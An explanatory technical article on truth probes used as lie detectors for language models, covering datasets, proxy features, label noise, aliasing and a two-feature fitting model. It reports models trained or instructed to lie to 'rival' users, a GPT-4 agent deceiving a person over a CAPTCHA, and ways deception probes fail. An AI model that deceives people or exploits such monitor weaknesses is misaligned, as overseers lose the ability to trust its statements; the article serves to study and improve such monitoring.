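# Proxy features in truth probing: when a probe reads something that matches truth only on its own dataset

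## What a truth probe is and what it means for it to read a proxy

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal values to score whether a statement is true. Researchers train it on statements they can already label true or false, hoping it will then work on statements they cannot. The training statements have to be simple and uncontroversial, and among such statements truth is correlated with many other properties. For example, the true ones tend to be widely believed and to contain words that often occur together. A probe that picked up one of these properties would score almost as well on the training statements as a probe that picked up truth, but it could do worse on different material.

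The method comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image networks to see how well each layer separated the categories. They called the classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, because a probe measures the network without changing it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied a similar method to truth in language models. Much of the later debate began with their datasets.

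People want such probes because a model's output is a poor guide to what the model takes to be true. A model sometimes produces a falsehood because it doesn't know the truth, but in other cases it apparently does know and produces the falsehood anyway. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives the example of an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be a human with poor eyesight. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives some early evidence that probing a model tends to be more accurate than asking it, and notes that the two methods sometimes disagree. Azaria and Mitchell hoped to run their probe alongside a model and flag or delete its false sentences. More recently, interest has shifted to deception, and "lie detectors" for language models now commonly consist of truth probes, as *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector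 Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) describes.

Truth probes don't yet work well enough for that job. *Did You Lie?* compared several detectors and found that every activation-based one did sharply worse when researchers had trained the model to lie than when they had prompted it to. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran eight earlier probes through three tests that set truth against something that usually accompanies it, and every probe failed at least one.

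### From a statement to a score

Given the sentence "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba," a language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each token's running vector (the residual stream), using information from that token and the ones before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models probed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries.

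The experimenter picks one token and one layer. The token is usually the last, because each activation can draw only on its own token and those before it. The activation for the final full stop can therefore reflect the whole sentence, including "Aruba", which comes too late to affect the activation for "Oranjestad". Choosing the layer takes more trial and error. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used late layers, guessing that a model works out grammar and word meaning before anything like truth. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers in each of two 32-layer models, and the best was the 20th in one and the 16th in the other.

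Call the chosen activation $x$. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of $x$, collected in a vector $w$, plus a constant $b$, and it computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight in $w$, adds the products together with $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 normally counts as "true". The probe receives only the activation, not the sentence itself. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the score depends on how far along that direction the activation lies.

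The weights come from statements labelled 1 for true and 0 for false. Logistic regression, the usual method, adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring the scores as close as possible to the labels, with the heaviest penalty for confident mistakes. The difference-in-means method computes $w$ directly by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones: $w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods classify about equally well on larger models. Both methods use only the labels to tell true statements from false ones, so, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a probe most directly learns to predict the label, which is the same as truth only insofar as the labels are right.

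### The statements and the tests

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements on six topics. For five topics, they turned rows from a table of facts into true sentences ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false ones by swapping in the value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth, Scientific Facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each, which produced sentences like "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density". Two people checked these, and Azaria and Mitchell removed the 48 that either person questioned.

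Their probe was not linear. It was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not get by on having learned about, say, cities. These are the accuracies at the best layer of each model, where guessing would give about 50%:

| Topic | Statements | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81% | 92% |
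| Inventions | 876 | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical Elements | 930 | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific Facts | 612 | 68% | 83% |
| Average | | 71% | 83% |

Asking OPT directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave 54%. So the activations contained useful information that was missing from OPT's answers.

How much a score like 83% means depends on what the test and training statements have in common. Machine learning researchers ordinarily shuffle one dataset, fit on most of it and test on the rest, as Marks and Tegmark do with an 80/20 split when they test a probe on its own dataset. This guards against a probe that has merely memorised its examples, but not against one that relies on quirks of the dataset, because the held-out fifth has the same quirks. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) makes the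 general point that shuffling destroys the information that would show which patterns are stable and which belong to one way of collecting data.

The harder test is transfer, where the experimenter applies the finished probe, without retraining, to a dataset made differently. Leaving out a topic is only a small step towards this, since five of the six topics came from the same recipe and the probe can use anything the recipe built into all five. When later researchers tested on data that differed more, the results got worse. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that Azaria and Mitchell's probe carried over poorly to statements generated by language models. Because of failures like these, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes performance on different data over performance on similar data.

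Besides accuracy, most recent work reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

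AUROC does not depend on where the cut-off lies, which can matter a lot. Azaria and Mitchell also tried their probe on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. At the 28th layer, with a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy was only 64%, although the AUROC was 0.76. The probe ranked the sentences fairly well but scored nearly all of them too high. When they used some of the sentences to set a new cut-off of about 0.88, accuracy on the others rose to 71%.

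### What a proxy is

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in which someone trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the classifier does very well by sorting green from beige, but then fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) documents the cow failure in real recognition systems, which found cows in alpine meadows but missed them at the seaside. Levinstein and Herrmann applied the example to truth probes, where the equivalent of the pasture is any property that true training sentences have and false ones lack.

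To put this exactly, let $D$ be the statements on which someone fits and tests a probe, let $t(s)$ be 1 if statement $s$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let $p(s)$ be some other yes-or-no property of statements. Then $p$ is a proxy for truth on $D$ if

- $p(s) = t(s)$ for all or nearly all $s$ in $D$,
- $p$ and $t$ come apart on statements outside $D$, and
- the model's activations encode $p$ in a form that the probe can use.

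Azaria and Mitchell's dataset contains a possible proxy for truth. Its true sentences about cities join two names from the same row of a table, while the false ones join names from different rows, so "the two names in this sentence belong together" agrees with truth almost everywhere in the dataset. But the names in "Aruba is a city in Oranjestad" belong together, and the sentence is false. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model partway to representing truth might represent this kind of feature, which they call "close association". Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven other candidates.

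People use the word "proxy" loosely for three things: a property, a feature and a direction. The property belongs to sentences, and we can check it without looking at the model. The feature is a pattern in the model's activations that varies with the property. The direction $w$ belongs to the probe and is the result of the fitting procedure. A property that matches the labels perfectly does no harm if the model doesn't encode it at the chosen layer. A direction need not line up with any single feature. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where logistic regression misses the truth direction even though no other feature is correlated with truth. If the direction of an unrelated feature is not orthogonal to the truth direction, the procedure tilts $w$ to cancel the interference, so the probe classifies correctly even though $w$ differs from the truth direction.

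So it is safer to define "the probe reads a proxy" by the probe's scores than by its weights $w$. A probe reads $p$ to the extent that its score follows $p$ on statements where $p$ and $t$ disagree. The same weights can use both $p$ and $t$, so a probe can read a proxy partially.

In the limiting case, truth and the proxy $p$ agree on every example in the fitting data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing. Fitting a probe for truth and fitting one for $p$ by the same procedure then give the same weights, so no one can tell from that data which of the two the probe reads. Jayabahu also cautions that if a probe recovers the true answer on cases where truth and $p$ differ, this shows that the information is present in the activations but leaves open whether the model believes it or uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this gap between presence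 and use as a main limitation of probing in general.

### Two problems that are easy to mistake for this one

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect by giving part-of-speech probes a second task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag. A probe could do well on that task only by memorising the words. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a gap (they call it selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points, so its high score on the real task is very weak evidence about the model. Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar but rougher check on their non-linear probe. When they shuffled the true and false labels, accuracy on the training data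 fell from 86.4% to 62.5%.

High selectivity, a large drop in accuracy when the labels are shuffled, is decent evidence against memorising but no evidence against a proxy. Shuffling breaks the labels' match with "the names belong together" as well as their match with truth, so a probe that read the association would show the same drop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the target property. This seems too generous for truth probes, because high selectivity shows only that the activations encode something that matched the labels.

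The other problem is that the model may not know whether a statement is true, and a probe can't find in the activations what the model never learned. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that this was why their results were so much worse on Chemical Elements and Animals than on Cities. The remedy is to choose statements the model knows. Marks and Tegmark use only statements it very likely understands. Von Klinski and colleagues test the model's knowledge by asking it each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt, and they discard the questions where its answer disagrees with the facts.

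Even without such filtering, the pattern of errors helps to show whether the probe is reading a proxy or the model simply lacks information about which statements are true. If the model lacks that information, the probe should fail to separate true statements from false ones, and its AUROC should be near 0.5. If the probe is reading a proxy, its AUROC can fall far below 0.5 on statements where the proxy conflicts with truth. In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe with near-perfect scores on plain sentences about cities had an AUROC of about 0 on the same kind of sentence with a "not" in it. Missing information would not explain this result, because the probe still separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly but ranked the false ones higher.

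## Why labelled examples cannot separate truth from a property that matches it

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that labelled data can't remove every proxy a probe might read instead of truth, though they accept that better training data would remove some.

The model must be in a position to know whether a training statement is true, and the experimenter must be able to label it beyond dispute. Levinstein and Herrmann think the labelling requirement is the harder one. It excludes opinions ("Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time"), loose descriptions ("France is hexagonal"), disputed predictions about the minimum wage, claims about moral responsibility, explanations of why Caesar invaded Gaul, and scientific claims that experts still argue over or might revise. The remaining statements are mostly the kind found in reference works. True statements of this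 kind tend to be widely believed, easy to confirm online and acceptable to say in company, while false ones tend to be none of these.

The labels give no information about whether properties that match truth on the labelled examples still match it on statements whose truth people don't know, which are the ones they want a probe for.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, had already described a similar difficulty in a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to judge. Training might produce a "direct translator", which expresses what the predictor represents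 about the room in human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Both answer every training question correctly, so the training data do not favour either. They give different answers when someone has tampered with the camera so well that no viewer would notice.

### The eleven candidate properties

Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that would have given a probe high scores on the datasets they used. The logical relation between each property and truth determines which mistakes a probe that tracks the property would make on other statements.

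| Relation to truth | Properties | Mistakes of a probe that reads one |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower | True, and also: free of negation; in the style of Wikipedia; easy to verify online; verifiable; socially acceptable to assert; commonly believed | Rejects some true statements |
| Wider | Either true or: asserted in textbooks; believed by most Westerners; ambiguous | Accepts some statements that are not true |
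| Separate | Accepted by the scientific community; believed by person X | Both |

These mistakes would have different consequences in a lie detector. A detector that tracked "true and commonly believed" would flag every falsehood, but it would also flag true statements that are not commonly believed. One that tracked "true or asserted in textbooks" would never flag a true statement, but it would miss every error that a textbook contains. One that tracked "believed by person X" would miss the falsehoods X believes and flag the truths X doesn't believe.

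The grouping also helps us interpret very low scores. No negated sentence has the property "true and free of negation", so a probe that read this property would score all negated sentences low and could not rank the true ones against the false ones. Its AUROC on negated sentences would be about 0.5. Poulis and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0, so the probe must have read something that false negated sentences have and true ones lack, such as "this would be true without the 'not'". That property differs from truth, although it matches truth perfectly on affirmative sentences.

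### When some of the labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. If some are wrong, a probe that reads a proxy can score higher than one that reads truth.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 statements, and common belief agrees with truth on 970 of them. With correct labels, a probe that read truth perfectly would score 100%, and one that read common belief perfectly would score 97%. But if the labellers shared the common mistake on 20 of the 30 exceptions, the belief probe would match the labels on 970 + 20 = 990 statements, and the truth probe on 970 + 10 = 980.

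| Test | Probe that reads belief | Probe that reads truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 statements, correct labels | 97.0% | 100% |
| The same statements, 20 exceptions mislabelled | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Only statements on which belief and truth differ, correct labels | 0% | 100% |

An experimenter who kept the more accurate probe from the middle row would keep the one that fails completely in the last row.

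In general, let $d$ be the fraction of statements on which belief and truth differ, and let $m$ be the fraction of those whose labels follow belief. If the other labels are correct, the accuracies are

$$\text{belief probe} = 1 - d(1-m), \qquad \text{truth probe} = 1 - dm.$$

The belief probe scores higher than the truth probe whenever $m$ is above one half, however small $d$ is. Labelling errors on the other statements lower both scores equally, so careless slips don't affect the comparison much. But a few errors that follow common belief can determine which probe scores higher, and in the example they make up only 2% of the labels.

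Even with perfect labels, a truth probe in the example can outscore the belief probe by only a narrow margin. Real probes make errors, and a model might encode common belief more cleanly than truth. If the truth probe erred on 4% of the statements, it would score 96%, below the belief probe's 97%.

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that Azaria and Mitchell's Scientific Facts dataset includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not unambiguously true. They otherwise praise the dataset, and they don't estimate how many such sentences it contains, so the example illustrates the risk but doesn't show that label errors misled Azaria and Mitchell's probe.

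Careful checking, such as Azaria and Mitchell's removal of questioned sentences, reduces label errors but probably also lowers $d$. A checker is likely to question a sentence that is true but sounds wrong, or false but sounds right, and those are the sentences on which truth and common belief differ. Removing them leaves fewer statements that could be used to distinguish truth from common belief.

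If labellers honestly record what they think, the property "believed by the labellers" matches every label, including the wrong ones, so its $m$ is 1 by definition. Christiano and colleagues point out that any labelling mistake counts in favour of the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu tested the extreme case, in which truth and another property agree on every fitting example ($d = 0$) and disagree on every test example ($d = 1$).

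The experiment is a game about a secret bit, which is either 0 or 1. The system prompt states the bit, for example as the current setting of an "access flag". A user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. To play well, the model must tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. The user also supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with one letter. The code changes on every trial so that the probe can't use the letter as a stand-in for the answer.

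Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer. If the bit is 1, the prescribed answer is 1 for an ally and 0 for a rival. Jayabahu fitted logistic regression probes to predict the bit from the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies. (These probes read the value of the bit, not whether a particular reply is true.)

On ally trials, the prescribed answer always matches the bit, so training a probe on either one's labels gives the same probe. That probe is then applied to rival trials, where the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit.

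It follows that the probe's two AUROCs on rival trials, one for each meaning, must add up to one. AUROC compares pairs of trials with opposite labels, and replacing the bit with the prescribed answer swaps every label. The pairs and the scores stay the same, but every correct ranking becomes a wrong one and every wrong ranking a correct one, while ties still count as half. So

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

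Jayabahu checked this at 751 combinations of experimental configuration and layer. The largest discrepancy was $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error. The equation follows from the labels alone, so the check tests the code and provides no evidence about the models.

The main result comes from Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model that Jayabahu trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the last layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, so the low AUROC does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped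 representing it. The ally-only probes had ranked the trials by something closer to the prescribed answer.

The bit matches the prescribed answer when the user is an ally and is its opposite when the user is a rival. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's status can express this rule, so the mixed probe cannot rely on those two features alone. A linear probe needs some further feature, and one that carries the bit itself would be enough.

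### What decides which property the probe reads

When two properties match on every ally trial, those trials don't determine which property a probe trained only on them will follow on rival trials. In the same Gemma model, ally-only probes at earlier layers ranked rival trials perfectly by the true bit. In one run, the AUROC had fallen to 0.354 at layer 26 and to 0.008 at layer 27. The labels and fitting procedure were the same at every layer, so the difference must come from how the model encodes the two properties at each layer.

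Training can also lower a truth probe's AUROC. Jayabahu followed Llama-3.1-8B through three training runs on a version of the game without letter codes. The last-layer truth AUROC was still 1.000 when the model lied to rivals on about half of the trials. It began to fall only when the model lied on about 94% of trials in one run and 97% or more in the other two. But across the models and prompts, neither the rate of lying nor the model's confidence in its answers predicted which probes would reverse.

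Aliased labels don't always stop a probe from tracking truth. A Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral-7B trained with letter codes learned to give rivals one fixed value, whatever the bit was. Probes fitted only on ally trials from these models had truth AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials, even though their fitting labels were just as ambiguous as Gemma's.

The clearest demonstration that ordinary validation misses the problem uses an unmodified model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording, and tested it, unchanged, on the other fourteen. Its truth AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When Jayabahu instead fitted a new probe on ally trials for each wording, the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one wording, the fixed probe and the new one both classified every held-out ally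 trial correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.986 and 0.080. The experimenter could not have used results on ally trials to tell which probe to trust.

Fixed probes are not always safer. In a different test, Jayabahu applied probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, without refitting, to a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit. One probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

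### When two labels agree only most of the time

Outside a designed game, two properties usually agree on most examples rather than all. Jayabahu works out one such case, in which researchers train a deception probe by giving a model matched honest and deceptive instructions and using the instruction as the label. What they want to detect is whether the model lied, and a model doesn't always do as it is told. If it lies at rate $d_{\text{honest}}$ under the honest instruction and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ under the deceptive one, and the trials divide equally between them, the two labels agree at the rate

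$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right].$$

This applies to trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. Gemma-2-9B never lied under one honest instruction and lied on 89% of trials under a mild deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 94.5% of trials.

To find out which property the probe reads, an experimenter needs enough trials on which the labels disagree. Jayabahu uses 25 as a bare minimum. Collecting 25 disagreements takes about 500 trials at 95% agreement and about 2,500 at 99%. At 100%, no number of trials is enough. The dataset in the worked example has 3% exceptions, so it would need about 830 statements to supply 25, and someone would have to label those exceptions correctly.

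Jayabahu also fitted a probe on the instruction label and checked whether it could tell lies from truthful answers when the instruction was always deceptive. It had an AUROC of 0.607 at the last layer for one held-out wording of the instructions. For another wording, a probe fitted in the same way had an AUROC of 0.080. Both the fitting and the test wordings differ between these results, so they don't show why the scores differ, but they make it hard to describe such a probe as a lie detector.

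### Limits of the experiment

Jayabahu's constructive result is weaker than the scores of 1.000 suggest. The prompt contains the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt rather than a judgement about what is true. Mixed fitting also used 700 examples, against roughly 350 for the other method, and included labelled rival trials. Jayabahu did not compare the two methods on equal amounts of data, so we can't credit all of the improvement to separating the labels. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying might also have no labelled lies to add.

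A second version of the game partly addresses the copying worry. The prompt gives two quantities and a rule, such as that a bit is 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. The mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model had to work something out first. But this model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered correctly on only 73.3% of ally trials, and three attempts to train models to play this version properly failed. The experiment therefore doesn't reproduce the main result for a truth that the model has to infer.

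It does provide an unusually clear example of a proxy. When Jayabahu always used the "greater than" form of the rule, the bit matched which of the two quantities was larger. A probe fitted on those trials reached an AUROC of 1.000 at layer 8, much earlier than a probe fitted on both forms of the rule did. On trials with the rule reversed, its AUROC was 0 at layers 16 and 20. By layer 28, a probe fitted the same way scored 0.939 on the reversed rule, so it mostly followed the bit at that depth.

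A probe that reads the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it. Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals. At strengths up to 1.35 times the length of a typical activation, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma model that lied because of its instructions, the ally-only direction changed the answers more than the mixed direction did, even though it was much worse at ranking the truth. These interventions push every trial the same way, so even a large effect might only be a bias towards one answer.

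According to Jayabahu, the game shows that a truth score below chance doesn't by itself establish that a model has lost or hidden the truth. It doesn't show that aliasing caused any of the failures other researchers have reported.

### How much the argument proves

No finite set of labelled examples can single out any concept, so the fact that labelled examples can't single out truth is not enough to show a problem specific to truth probes. A thousand photographs of cats also fit the concept "cat photographed before 2030", but nobody worries that a cat classifier has learned that concept. The ambiguity is a particular problem for truth probes only if models encode the competing properties in a usable form and those properties are harder to rule out than usual.

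Some of the eleven candidates look implausible on the first count. For example, there is no obvious reason for a model to compute "true and in the style of Wikipedia" as a single feature. A linear probe could build it by adding a truth feature to a style feature and setting a threshold high enough that only sentences with both pass. But if every training sentence, true or false, is in the style of Wikipedia, the style feature is constant, so including it would not help ordinary fitting separate the labels. "True and free of negation" is more plausible, but only because a model might encode the truth of affirmative and negated sentences along different directions.

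Common belief is much more plausible. It varies with the labels, and tracking it would help a model trained to predict human writing, because what people write depends on what they believe. The same holds for the beliefs of a particular person. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes work in which linear probes accurately recovered beliefs from two different perspectives. So some models encode at least the "believed by person X" kind of property, and linear probes can read it.

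Levinstein and Herrmann themselves argue that tracking truth could help a model to predict text, much as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. If a model represents truth clearly enough, a probe might find it even though the labels don't separate it from other properties that match them. Levinstein and Herrmann left this possibility open in the 2024 version of their paper, published in *Philosophical Studies*, and called it a highly empirical question. This seems right, so although the labelling argument shows that labels don't guarantee that a probe reads truth, the probe may still do so. However, the argument from usefulness doesn't favour truth over what writers believe. Most text reflects its writer's beliefs, and truth helps with prediction beyond that only where facts affect the text in some other way, for instance through a measurement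 that surprised the person reporting it.

Truth is harder to isolate than most concepts because some of the examples needed to separate it from other properties are difficult to produce. To find out whether a classifier recognises cows or grass, someone can photograph a cow on a beach, and nobody will dispute the label. Some of the properties a probe might read instead of truth are just as easy to rule out. Negated sentences and sentences in an informal style are simple to write and label, and popular misconceptions supply cases where common belief is wrong. But an experimenter can't label a true statement that nobody is able to verify, and can't deliberately collect statements that the experimenter wrongly believes. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that refining the data will eliminate some of these properties but not all, and that isolating truth is "even more challenging than usual". Their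 shorter account, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, says only that it might be. The stronger wording is justified for separating truth from the labellers' beliefs, but not for separating it from negation or style.

Experimenters can make statements true by construction, so that the labels are right whatever the labellers believe about the world. Jayabahu's game does this, because the experimenter sets the bit. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest something similar with chance. If the model is told that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, "the ball drawn is purple" has a known probability of 0.4. But these statements are true only within the prompt, and a probe that succeeds on them might fail on facts that the model learned in training.

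Another approach is to simulate not knowing the answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder material, using the correct answers only to mark the results. They argue that the usual test datasets are too easy, because truth is their most prominent feature and every item has a definite answer. In one test, they added an irrelevant feature, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with the solution, to randomly chosen correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. In another, they mixed mathematics with political value judgements, to which a good method should give middling scores. This second test is directly relevant to "true or ambiguous", since a training set of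 only clear-cut statements has no examples of how to score ambiguous ones. The easy-to-hard probe and the other methods they tried all did significantly worse on datasets with these difficulties than on those without. Combining labelled easy examples with unlabelled hard ones recovered only part of the loss.

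## How fitting gives a correlated feature weight in the probe

When a proxy matches truth on most of the training statements, a fitted probe usually gives some weight to both the proxy and truth. Each weight depends on how strongly the model encodes the two features, how often they differ, and how noisy the activations are. A simplified model with only two features is enough to derive this relationship.

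### The difference in means

Suppose each activation is the sum of a truth feature, a proxy feature and noise:

$$x = aTu + bFv + \varepsilon.$$

$T$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. $F$ is 1 for statements with the proxy property and −1 for those without it. The directions $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and are at right angles, and $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the model encodes each feature. The noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $s^2$ in every direction. Half of the statements are true, half have the proxy property, and $r$ is the correlation between $T$ and $F$ on the training set. $T$ and $F$ agree on a fraction $(1+r)/2$ of the training statements, so $r = 0.9$ means 95% agreement.

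Among the true statements $F$ averages $r$, and among the false ones it averages $-r$. The noise averages to zero in both classes. The class averages are therefore $\mu^+ = au + brv$ and $\mu^- = -(au + brv)$, and the difference-in-means direction is

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^- = 2(au + brv).$$

The proxy gets the weight $br$ simply because it is more common among true statements than among false ones.

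Now apply this probe to new data, where the correlation between $T$ and $F$ is $r'$. The average score of the true statements minus that of the false ones is

$$2(au + brv)\cdot 2(au + br'v) = 4(a^2 + b^2rr').$$

If the model encodes a proxy twice as strongly as truth ($a = 1$, $b = 2$) and $r = 0.9$, then $a^2 + b^2rr'$ is 4.24 on data like the training set, where $r' = 0.9$. If the correlation flips to $r' = -0.9$, the value falls to −2.24, so true statements score lower on average than false ones.

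Apart from noise and a constant factor, the score in this example is $T + 3.6F$. True statements with the proxy property score 4.6 and false ones 2.6, while true statements without it score −2.6 and false ones −4.6. With little noise and a cut-off at zero, the probe's accuracy is 95% on the training data and 5% on the new data. Its AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.098.

A strongly encoded proxy can cause a reversal even if it matches truth only loosely. On data where the proxy always conflicts with truth ($r' = -1$), this probe reverses whenever $r$ exceeds $a^2/b^2 = 0.25$, which means the proxy agrees with truth on more than 62.5% of the training statements. A weak proxy can go unnoticed. Klein (2026) points out in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that if truth and the proxy are coded as 0 or 1, the scores $T$ and $T + \alpha F$ both have an AUROC of 1 for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, even though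 only the second depends on the proxy.

Klein also simulated a version of the two-feature model in 256 dimensions, with both features equally strong. When the features agreed on 90% of the training examples ($r = 0.8$), changing only the proxy moved the scores of several kinds of linear probe about 0.75 times as far as changing the target did. The formula above predicts 0.8 for a difference-in-means probe.

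Changing the training data can fix this. Pooling equal amounts of data with correlations $r$ and $-r$ makes the overall correlation zero, so $w = 2au$ and the probe gives the proxy no weight, even though the model still encodes it. Klein found that decorrelated training also removed most of the systematic effect in real reviews and biographies.

The proportions matter, though. A mixture of three parts data with $r = 1$ and one part with $r = -1$ still has a correlation of 0.5. In the example, a difference-in-means probe fitted on that mixture would reverse on the smaller part, because $1 + 4 \times 0.5 \times (-1) = -1$.

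### What a few exceptions can do

The difference in means ignores how much statements vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this variation:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around the average of their own class. The correction reduces the weight on directions along which statements with the same label differ a lot.

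Along $u$, statements of one class differ only by noise, so the variance is $s^2$. Along $v$ they also differ because some of them are exceptions, statements on which the proxy disagrees with truth. Within a class $F$ has variance $1 - r^2$, so the variance along $v$ is $b^2(1-r^2) + s^2$. Leaving out a common factor of 2, the corrected weights are

$$w_T = \frac{a}{s^2}, \qquad w_F = \frac{br}{b^2(1-r^2)+s^2}.$$

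In the example with $s = 0.1$, the weight on truth is 100 and the weight on the proxy is 2.3. One exception in twenty is enough to leave the proxy with almost no influence on the probe.

To see what happens with more noise, we can calculate the AUROC on conflicting cases. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a standard formula for a fixed probe on new data: if the scores in each class follow a normal distribution and the classes are balanced, then

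$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{SNR}}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Here SNR is the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and normally distributed noise, the formula gives these AUROCs on conflicting cases:

| Probe | $s = 0.1$ | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth feature alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
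| Difference in means, $r = 0.9$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Corrected, $r = 0.9$ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Corrected, $r = 0.99$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Either method, $r = 1$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

With low noise, the correction fixes the probe even when only one statement in 200 is an exception ($r = 0.99$). With more noise, the same exceptions no longer help, because the variation they cause along $v$ is small compared with the noise. The proxy also becomes useful for predicting the training labels, because the truth feature alone now makes mistakes. Giving the proxy weight is then not an error by the standard of the training data.

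The correction also limits the proxy's contribution to the score, $bw_F$, which never exceeds $r/(1-r^2)$ however strongly the proxy is encoded (however large $b$ is). Truth contributes $a^2/s^2$, so the corrected probe ranks conflicting cases correctly, on average, if $a/s$ is above about 2.2 for $r = 0.9$ or about 7.1 for $r = 0.99$. In a difference-in-means probe, the proxy contributes $b^2r$, which grows without limit as $b$ increases.

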